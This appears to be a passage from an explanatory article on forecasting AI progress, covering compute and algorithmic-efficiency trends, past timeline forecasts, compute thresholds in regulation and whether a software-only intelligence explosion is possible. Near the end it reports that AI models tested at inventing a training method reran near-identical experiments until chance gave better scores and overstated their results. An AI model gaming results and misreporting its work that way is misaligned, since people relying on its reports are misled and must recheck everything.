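Neither trend can continue forever, so Epoch AI guessed a limit for each. In a typical run of its simulation, spending on one training run could not exceed about 0.14% of world output, or $165 billion in 2023, and efficiency could not rise more than about 160,000-fold in total.

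### What forecasters assumed about efficiency

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report for the funder Open Philanthropy estimated the requirement by comparing AI training with the human brain and with evolution. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, answered some questions that matched Cotra's inputs. Epoch AI's 2023 forecast used the "Direct Approach", which derives the requirement from a scaling law. In the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner counted orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 and has since built a more detailed model.

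| Forecast | Efficiency gain per year | Basis | Central date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra, 2020 | 1.2 to 1.4 times | Image classifiers, adjusted downward | 2050, revised to 2040 in 2022 |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 1.5 times | Forecasts for image classifiers | About 2090, using Cotra's model |
| Direct Approach, 2023 | 1.8 to 2.3 times | Image classifiers, adjusted downward | 2029 |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | About 3 times | Published trends and judgment | 2027 |
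| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Calculated inside the model | Research compute, labor and skill | 2027 |

The first three dates are for transformative AI, which would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The last two are for AI that can do the work of AI researchers.

The Direct Approach started from an efficiency gain of 2.5 times a year in image recognition. Epoch AI adjusted this rate by a factor from a staff poll, because progress toward transformative AI might be faster or slower than in image recognition. The typical factor lowers the rate to 1.8 times a year, or to 2.3 with the higher starting value in the forecast's appendix. All three of the older inputs were below the usual estimate for language models, which is 2.8 times a year.

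### Cotra's forecast and what happened

Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She lengthened this halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years, reasoning that researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a task that no AI can yet do. She should have shortened it instead, though her argument was reasonable, because efficiency gains have generally been faster for harder targets and AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target by 2020. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

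For the years from 2025 to 2040, her inputs imply that effective compute grows 2.3- to 2.6-fold a year: spending doubles every two years, FLOP per dollar doubles every two and a half, and efficiency rises at the rate in the table. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares such inputs with Epoch AI's measurements and finds actual growth of 10.7-fold a year, of which physical compute contributed 3.6-fold and efficiency 3-fold. (It gives the expected growth as 3.6-fold too, but that seems to be the measured figure for physical compute, copied by mistake.)

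Astral Codex Ten attributes the late date mainly to efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency accounts for a little over half of the difference between 2.5-fold and 10.7-fold growth. Physical compute accounts for the rest, partly because Cotra's model left out the trend toward longer training runs. If compute grew 5-fold, the higher estimate, it would account for slightly more than half.

Cotra's spending forecast was good in comparison. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, and Grok 4 cost about $500 million. The superforecasters, who made their predictions two years later, expected only $35 million by 2024. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 had already cost more than that.

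Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, explains that many of the forecasters estimated current costs and added a modest multiplier. They expected spending to double only every 8.4 years after 2024, which is the main reason their inputs push the date to about 2090. Hadshar also judged Cotra's forecast of FLOP per dollar more accurate than the forecasters'. That is less clear now, because Grok 4's cost works out to about 1e18 FLOP per dollar, closer to the superforecasters' 7e17 than to Cotra's 3.8e18.

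Cotra's 2022 revision brought the date forward by ten years, mainly because she had come to think that automating AI research would be enough to transform the world. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which built on Cotra's, originally gave a date of around 2040. It gives about 2030 when updated with Epoch AI's measured growth rates and a newer estimate of how much research AI can already automate.

None of this shows that 2030 is right, since transformative AI by these definitions has not arrived. But the growth rates could be tested within a few years, and they proved wrong. Cotra had also entered efficiency and hardware progress as single values instead of ranges, a related flaw that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, noticed at the time. As a result, the model gave only about an 8% chance that enough compute would be available by 2030. A wider range for efficiency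 would have raised that probability.

### What happens if compute slows down?

Suppose that compute has been growing 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, and that compute growth then drops to 2-fold a year. The table shows how long effective compute would take to grow a thousandfold, which is roughly the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 if efficiency tripled each year between them.

| Case | Compute growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute growth per year | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
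| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No slowdown | 5 times | 3 times | 15 times | 2.6 years |
| Efficiency is independent of compute | 2 times | 3 times | 6 times | 3.9 years |
| Efficiency follows compute | 2 times | 1.6 times | 3.2 times | 5.9 years |

The last row assumes that efficiency growth slows along with compute growth, keeping the old ratio between them on a logarithmic scale. That ratio is ln 3 / ln 5, or 0.68, so when compute doubles, efficiency improves by a factor of 2^0.68, or 1.6. The compute slowdown adds 1.3 years if efficiency is independent of compute and 3.3 years if the two are linked in this way, so a forecaster who expects compute growth to slow has to decide how much efficiency depends on it.

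In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model the case where efficiency gains depend on compute. They assume that researchers find better methods by running experiments, that experiments need compute, and that ideas get harder to find. Under these assumptions, the long-run growth rate of efficiency is proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute. If all research and development compute grows half as fast, the logarithm of METR's time horizon also grows half as fast.

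They then applied OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows after about 2028. With that slowdown, models would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. They would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than on the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the growth they need comes after the slowdown.

Adding human researchers to the model changes little. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would slow the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

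The evidence for this link is weak. Compute and time horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so data from those years can't show what happens to efficiency when compute growth slows. The model also assumes that AI researchers couldn't make up for the missing compute.

### From effective compute to capability

The slowdown table stops at effective compute. Converting that into a capability is the least reliable step, and each forecast handles it differently.

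Cotra weighed several biological comparisons. The most demanding one, the computation in all animal brains over the course of evolution, was about 1e45 FLOP. Astral Codex Ten notes that the highest and lowest comparisons roughly cancel out, leaving an average near the most plausible one, which is based on the human brain and tasks that take hours to days. The post leaves open whether this was good design or luck.

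The Direct Approach is based on how much text a judge would have to read to tell a model's writing from an expert's. The lower the model's loss, the more text the judge needs. Epoch AI assumed that AI would be transformative once a human judge needed between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens. The midpoint of that range on a log scale is about 21,000 tokens, or roughly four scientific papers. Epoch AI also assumed that a human needs about 53 times as much text as an ideal judge, so an ideal judge would need about 400 tokens at that midpoint.

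On average, each token gives the ideal judge an amount of evidence equal to the model's reducible loss. Going from even odds to 90% confidence takes ln 9, or about 2.2 units of evidence, so to get there in 400 tokens, the reducible loss has to fall to about 2.2 / 400 = 0.0055. With the constants Epoch AI used, the scaling law gives roughly 1e34 FLOP for that loss. Because the method gives an upper bound, Epoch AI scaled its estimates down, which turns 1e34 into about 3e31.

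This result is extremely sensitive to how much more text a human judge needs than an ideal one, which Epoch AI called perhaps the most subjective input. Lowering that factor from 53 to 10, a value still plausible in Epoch AI's poll, would make the requirement about 2,500 times higher. Even with effective compute growing 15-fold a year, that would delay the date by almost three years.

Aschenbrenner relied on analogy instead. He estimated that effective compute would rise about 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4, about as much as it had between GPT-2 and GPT-4. That earlier increase had taken models from roughly a preschooler's level to a bright high-school student's, so he argued that another of the same size could plausibly produce an automated AI researcher by 2027. His growth rates have held up. Grok 4's training compute was slightly above his trend of half an order of magnitude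 a year, and an efficiency gain of 3-fold a year is a common estimate. But the scaling laws don't imply that equal proportional increases in effective compute produce equal gains in ability on a human scale.

Forecasters can test the conversion using time horizons. Whitfill and colleagues estimated from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families that ten times as much training compute makes a model's time horizon 2.8 times as long. At that rate, a thousandfold rise in effective compute would lengthen it 23-fold, from a working day to about a working month. Two model families are little evidence for this estimate, and the gains levelled off somewhat in the largest models. When the researchers inferred the rate of efficiency progress from the time-horizon trend, they got 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 2 to 37.

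The AI Futures Project also uses time horizons. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) extends METR's trend to an "Automated Coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. Nobody knows what time horizon that corresponds to. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that this method has "huge weaknesses" and added two alternatives, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up their programmers.

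The simplest version of the programming method needs only three numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the three, estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. If AI made programmers only 1.04 times as fast, the lowest value Kokotajlo considered plausible, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

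In the full model, all three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. But all three methods use the same projection of effective compute, so their agreement does not test that projection.

A model's usefulness can also change while its effective compute stays the same. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* expects large gains on very big programming tasks from fairly simple improvements to scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. This is part of why the author raised a forecast of progress in 2026.

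### The AI Futures Project's record

*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions to grade. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that its quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025. They raised this to about 75% after more data arrived, and the August update put it at 70 to 90%. That is a good result for a detailed scenario, although Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own predictions.

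Their dates for major milestones have been much less stable. The model behind *AI 2027* put the full automation of coding in 2027 or 2028. The December 2025 model moved it to about 2032, mostly because the group had changed how it modelled AI's contribution to research, and less because of new evidence. By spring, Kokotajlo's own median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, the three authors' medians were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030.

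In their November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast to 2027 for a harder milestone, an AI that makes all human AI researchers unnecessary. They calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given this speed-up less than a 4% chance. Simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028 for the milestone, while the full model, restricted to simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives February 2027.

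Lifland and colleagues conclude that their model was wrong, although an outcome it gave a 4% chance could have happened even if the model were right. The short-term predictions in *AI 2027* were off by 10 to 35%, while forecasts for the major milestones moved by several years in both directions within 20 months. A forecast date for one of these milestones is a current best guess that could easily change by a few years.

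### When can other developers afford it?

These forecasts are about when a capability first appears, which depends on the largest training runs and on frontier progress. The date when many developers can afford it depends on catch-up progress and prices, and forecasting that date can require assuming a much higher rate of efficiency gains.

Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train in 2025. The table shows how long it would take before a developer could match it with a smaller budget, assuming a dollar buys 1.3 times as many FLOP each year.

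| Yearly fall in compute needed | Yearly fall in cost | Wait until $50 million is enough | Wait until $5 million is enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 3.9 times | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |
| 10 times | 13 times | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |
| 20 times | 26 times | 0.7 years | 1.4 years |

A forecaster who used a rate of 3-fold here, instead of the catch-up rate of 10- to 20-fold, would predict the $5 million version up to two years too late. But the faster rates depend on followers being able to learn from the leaders' models.

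Open-weight models spread capabilities further, because anyone can download them and pay only to run them. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI's o1-preview and less than two months after the full o1. Epoch AI found that R1 matched o1, presumably at a fraction of the development cost. Epoch AI (2026) described Chinese open-weight models as closing in on American models released only months earlier.

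Capabilities can also move quickly from data centers to personal computers. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B matched the ECI score of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp seven months later. At 4 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp takes up about 336 gigabytes, while the Qwen model takes up 17.5 gigabytes and fits on a high-end gaming card.

The lag is shorter than a hardware comparison would suggest. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a large Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center. At a catch-up rate of 10- to 20-fold a year, a developer with 7% of the leader's compute would need 11 to 14 months to match the leader's current model. The real compute gap is probably smaller, because Chinese developers have also used Nvidia chips in other countries and the leaders don't devote a whole site to one training run.

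A constant lag in months can mean a growing gap in capability. A model six months behind the best models is 4 ECI points behind if they gain 8 points a year, and 8 points behind if they gain 16.

### Compute thresholds in regulation

Some governments have used training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP. A US executive order from 2023 required developers to report models above 1e26 FLOP until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

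Growing compute and rising efficiency weaken a fixed compute threshold in different ways. As compute gets cheaper and budgets grow, more developers train models that exceed it. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, a training run of 1e25 FLOP would cost only about $10 million. Epoch AI has built an interactive tool that projects how many models will exceed a given threshold.

Rising efficiency lets capable models stay below the EU's compute threshold. GPT-4 is above it, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scores 19 points higher on the ECI, used less than half the threshold amount. The pretraining compute of DeepSeek's V4-Pro is just below the threshold, although post-training could bring the total above it.

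A regulator who wants to cover only the largest current models would have to raise the compute threshold about 5-fold a year, from 1e25 FLOP to 2.5e26 after two years. To keep covering every model with a given capability, the regulator would instead have to lower it to about 1.1e24 FLOP after two years if efficiency rises 3-fold a year, or to 1e23 if it rises 10-fold.

The first approach suits risks that appear with the most capable models. The second suits risks from misuse of a known capability, but it would soon cover a very large number of developers, and many of their models would be harmless. Testing directly for the capability would therefore be more precise. The AI Act allows both kinds of adjustment, since the European Commission can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable.

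## Could efficiency keep rising if compute stopped growing?

Efficiency would almost certainly keep rising for a while, because researchers would still have chips to run experiments on and plenty of untested ideas. Nobody knows whether the gains would then fade or speed up. That depends mostly on whether AI systems doing research could make up for the lack of compute growth, and the best available data support both answers.

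If compute stopped growing, developers would still have a fixed stock of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists several things that could then limit progress. A lab could run short of compute to test ideas, to run AI researchers (inference), or to do large training runs. It could also run short of good data, or of people for the tasks that AI can't do. With a fixed number of chips, running more AI researchers leaves less compute for their experiments.

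### Substitutes and complements

Economists describe this kind of problem with a production function. Research effort F depends on compute for experiments K and on labor L, which includes both people and AI researchers:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so researchers with few chips can get by with fewer experiments by choosing them more carefully. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and extra researchers mostly wait for chips. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

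The table shows research effort when compute stays fixed, labor grows and γ is 0.5.

| Labor | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

If σ is 0.5, research effort can at most double, however many AI researchers a lab runs. If σ is 2, a thousand times the labor produces 266 times the research effort.

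Research effort then improves the algorithms:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and θ is a constant. λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. AI adds a feedback loop, because more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, which raises L. Whether progress then accelerates without limit depends on σ:

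| Elasticity σ | Condition for runaway progress with fixed compute |
| --- | --- |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

The first condition is implausible because it would mean that ideas get easier to find, so a fixed staff of humans could produce runaway progress without any AI. If σ and φ are both below 1, efficiency still rises, but by a smaller percentage each year.

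### One dataset, two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from what AI companies buy. When compute gets cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more compute per employee. The strength of that response is σ:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

where H is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. They collected 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. That makes compute and labor strong substitutes.

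They then tried a second version, in which the useful input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, calculated as research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. This changed the estimate of σ to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

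The two versions disagree because a FLOP became much cheaper relative to wages, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive because frontier models grew faster than compute got cheaper. Companies shifted their spending towards compute as the price of a FLOP fell, which is what they would do if compute could replace staff. But they also spent a growing share of their money on near-frontier experiments despite the rising price, which suggests that they had no good replacement for them.

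One result favors the second version. If the first were right, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. However, the second version has worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, although that number is one of the two inputs they want to study. It also puts the same training-compute figures on both sides of the equation, which helps explain the close fit (R² of 0.98). Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed a lot over time.

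| Sample or method | σ, using compute | σ, using frontier experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Excluding 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but the estimate of 0.89 is below 1, which implies that compute and labor are complements even in the first version. The estimate for 2020 onward has a standard error of 0.67, so it is also consistent with complements. The evidence for substitution is weaker than the main estimate suggests.

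Labs might get around the limit by running small experiments. If results carry over reliably from runs that use a thousandth of the compute of a frontier run, a lab can do 1,000 useful experiments with the compute of one frontier run. AI systems that were better than human researchers at predicting large-scale results from small runs could raise the number of useful experiments without new chips. However, many ideas that look good in small runs fail in large ones.

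### The case for a software-only acceleration

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and Daniel Eth have argued that once AI can do all of AI research, progress could run away through better algorithms and data alone. They call this a software intelligence explosion. The argument relies on a measure of the returns to research:

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

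If r is 1, doubling the total research done so far doubles efficiency. Once AI does the research, doubling efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers the same chips can run, which is just enough to keep efficiency doubling at a steady pace. If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. In the production function, r equals λ / (1 − φ), so r > 1 is the same condition as φ + λ > 1.

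*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects published estimates of r. The table's last column is a simple calculation that assumes AI does all the research, labor is the only input, and no work is duplicated.

| Basis of the estimate | Central r | Range | Time for each doubling of efficiency, compared with the last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 28% shorter |
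| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 13% shorter |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 11% shorter |
| Language models, mainly running costs | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 4% shorter |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 15% longer |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one of the ranges is.

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden simulated such a feedback loop. They held compute for experiments constant and let the AI workforce grow in proportion to software quality. They guess that there is about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. They attribute half of recent progress to software, so matching three years of total progress with software alone would take about six years of software improvement at the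 recent pace.

These estimates are weakest in their choice of research inputs. Staff at leading labs has grown about 2.4-fold a year since ChatGPT, but the labs' compute has grown too, and some of the efficiency gains came from running more experiments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a formula for technological research in general, with a σ of 1 and a weight of 0.7 on cognitive labor, because labor makes up about 70% of R&D spending. AI labs spend an unusually large share on compute, so the right weight for them is probably lower.

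Even a weight of 0.7 makes a large difference. Suppose efficiency has been rising 3-fold a year, staff 2.4-fold and research compute 5-fold:

| Inputs counted | Growth of inputs per year | r | r needed for runaway progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff only | 2.4 times | 1.3 | 1 |
| Staff (weight 0.7) and compute (0.3) | 3.0 times | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Counting compute lowers the estimate of r, because some past progress came from extra chips. It also raises the r needed, because the number of chips would no longer be growing. In this example, efficiency would have to rise about 4.8-fold a year to meet the condition. Some published estimates of the yearly efficiency gain are above that figure and others are below it.

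*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* adds another requirement. AI has to need less and less compute to run, and also take over a growing share of research tasks. If it only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people become the bottleneck. If it only learns new tasks, a fixed number of chips has to cover more of them. In simulations, the first condition held 56% of the time, the second 85%, and both together 49%. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. Runaway progress never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but it occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

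The 49% is not a forecast probability, and it probably overstates the chance of an explosion because the model leaves out compute for experiments.

### Limits on parallel work

A large number of AI researchers would also have to find useful work to do in parallel. Two teams that make the same discovery achieve little more than one team would. Standard models allow for some duplication through λ, but they still assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of designing, building and testing.

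In Trammell's model, research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the research inputs themselves or "parallelization technology", meaning the tools for dividing, coordinating and recombining work. Software that organizes AI agents into teams is an example. The outcome depends on how fast these tools improve:

| Improvement in parallelization technology | Result once AI does the research |
| --- | --- |
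| At least as fast as the growth in research inputs | The standard model's result still holds |
| Slower than inputs, but faster than technology in general | An explosion, but a slower one |
| Only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth | Possibly faster growth, but no lasting acceleration |

AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, because they can start with the same knowledge and share code and results immediately. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. But copies of one model tend to share biases, so a hundred of them may explore fewer ideas than a varied human team. Developers could eventually make the copies more diverse. Each copy could also become a better researcher, which would help even if no more copies worked in parallel.

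Some experiments take time however many chips a lab has, since each step of a training run depends on the one before. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that progress can't become infinitely fast if every round of improvement takes a fixed time. Even so, if each round needed a three-month training run and made AI ten times as efficient, efficiency would rise 10,000-fold in a year.

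### Scale dependence and Davidson's reply

Estimates of r based on past efficiency gains may also be too high, because some inventions became more valuable as compute grew. With fixed compute, that part of the gain would disappear. Davidson accepts this objection in principle.

Davidson replied in November 2026 that the effect on r is probably small, because AI companies are likely to measure their progress every few months. If growing compute raises a method's gain 1.7-fold in a year, as in the earlier example, it raises the gain only 1.14-fold in the first three months. A company that measures the gain after three months and then moves on to newer methods would count little of the later growth.

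This is a good answer if companies measure progress that way, but Davidson is guessing that they do. Even a small correction could matter, because r is so close to 1. In his example, a one-year efficiency gain of 3.3 times shrinks to 2.5 times when the company tests the new methods at the old scale. That reduces r by about a quarter, enough to lower it from 1.2 to 0.9.

The reply also doesn't work as a defense of public estimates that compare methods many years apart. Patel and Han's experiments at a fixed, small scale showed efficiency growing 1.57 times a year. With staff growing 2.4 times a year, that implies an r of only about 0.5. Results from such small runs may not apply to the largest ones, though.

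Scale dependence matters for policy too. Forethought considers it moderate evidence that attempts to limit algorithmic progress will fail if compute keeps growing.

### How much has AI sped up Anthropic's research?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on AI as a research input. METR staff studied the company for eleven weeks, using internal data and about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the speedup were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

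The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Either the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

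METR guesses that AI help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a twofold speed-up is a factor of about 1.7, the figure that Lifland and colleagues used to update their forecast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Davidson and Houlden assume that software and compute contributed equally to earlier progress. If so, and if compute's contribution kept its old pace, software's contribution must have tripled its pace for total progress to double its own.

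Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, including its estimates of algorithmic progress, saying the information could help competitors. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That would be strong evidence against the compute objection, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

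The public evidence is also consistent with other causes. dprkay notes that two of the eleven researchers METR quotes named hiring as one of the biggest factors, and another favored a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted. According to Mowshowitz, if we look only at publicly released models, their scores could fit a single jump with the Mythos family and no lasting change in pace. The case for a lasting acceleration relies on scores from unreleased models.

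METR's finding also doesn't show what would happen with fixed compute, because Anthropic's compute was growing quickly throughout. It is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, in which experiments are the only constraint and extra AI labor achieves nothing. But a σ of 0.5 would also allow a substantial one-time gain before compute became the limit.

AI help with research also uses a lot of compute. According to dprkay, AI use by OpenAI researchers at the 90th percentile doubled in about five weeks in summer 2026, reaching $7,500 a day per researcher. The real cost may be only a tenth of that if the figure uses list prices. Even so, usage couldn't keep doubling for long on a fixed stock of chips.

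### Can AI invent a training method on its own?

A software intelligence explosion requires AI to do the research, not just help people do it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether it can. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a post-training method better than a strong existing one, and gave each model 3,000 GPU-hours. It compared their methods with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

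Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. At equal training time, it achieved only 15% of the gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced better scores, and their reports overstated how useful and original the methods were. People therefore had to check all the work, which used up some of the labor that automation was supposed to save.

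Two newer models probably had the human method in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding it, and Claude Fable 5.1 tried it but dropped it after several bad results. Neither fully matched the original, so the bottleneck seems to include implementing ideas as well as coming up with them.

This is only one task, and a demanding one. The human method was successful enough to publish, and many human projects with the same budget would also fail. The result is compatible with METR's, since AI can speed up researchers a lot by writing code and running experiments long before it can replace them. But it means the acceleration at Anthropic does not yet show what would happen if AI did all the work.

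### An experiment that would separate the views

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Epoch AI, November 2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued that the debate relied on shaky data and assumptions, and that experiments were the best way to improve it. Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials to measure σ.

A useful trial would randomly assign different amounts of labor and compute to teams working on the same problem. One group would get a baseline amount of both, another ten times the labor, and a third ten times the labor and compute. Let σ be the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. If the two have equal weight, the second group's research effort should be 1.8 times the first group's when σ is 0.5, 3.2 times when it is 1, and 4.3 times when it is 2. The third group's effort should be ten times the first group's whatever σ is, so that group's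 results would show how much of the expected gain the teams lose to duplicated work.

AI agents make such trials much cheaper. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents a task such as speeding up NanoGPT training, and measuring each group's progress over a fixed period. The trial has to distinguish between two causes of limited progress, wasted parallel work and a shortage of remaining ideas. Either could explain why Prime Intellect's agents improved a NanoGPT record by only 2% in 10,000 runs.

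The researchers would then have to train much larger models with the winning methods. If the methods from teams with extra labor but few chips work just as well in large models, careful thought and small experiments could replace large experiments, as in Whitfill and Wu's first estimate. If those methods stop helping at scale while the ones from teams with more compute keep working, the second estimate is closer to the truth, and fixed compute would slow efficiency gains even with an unlimited supply of AI researchers.
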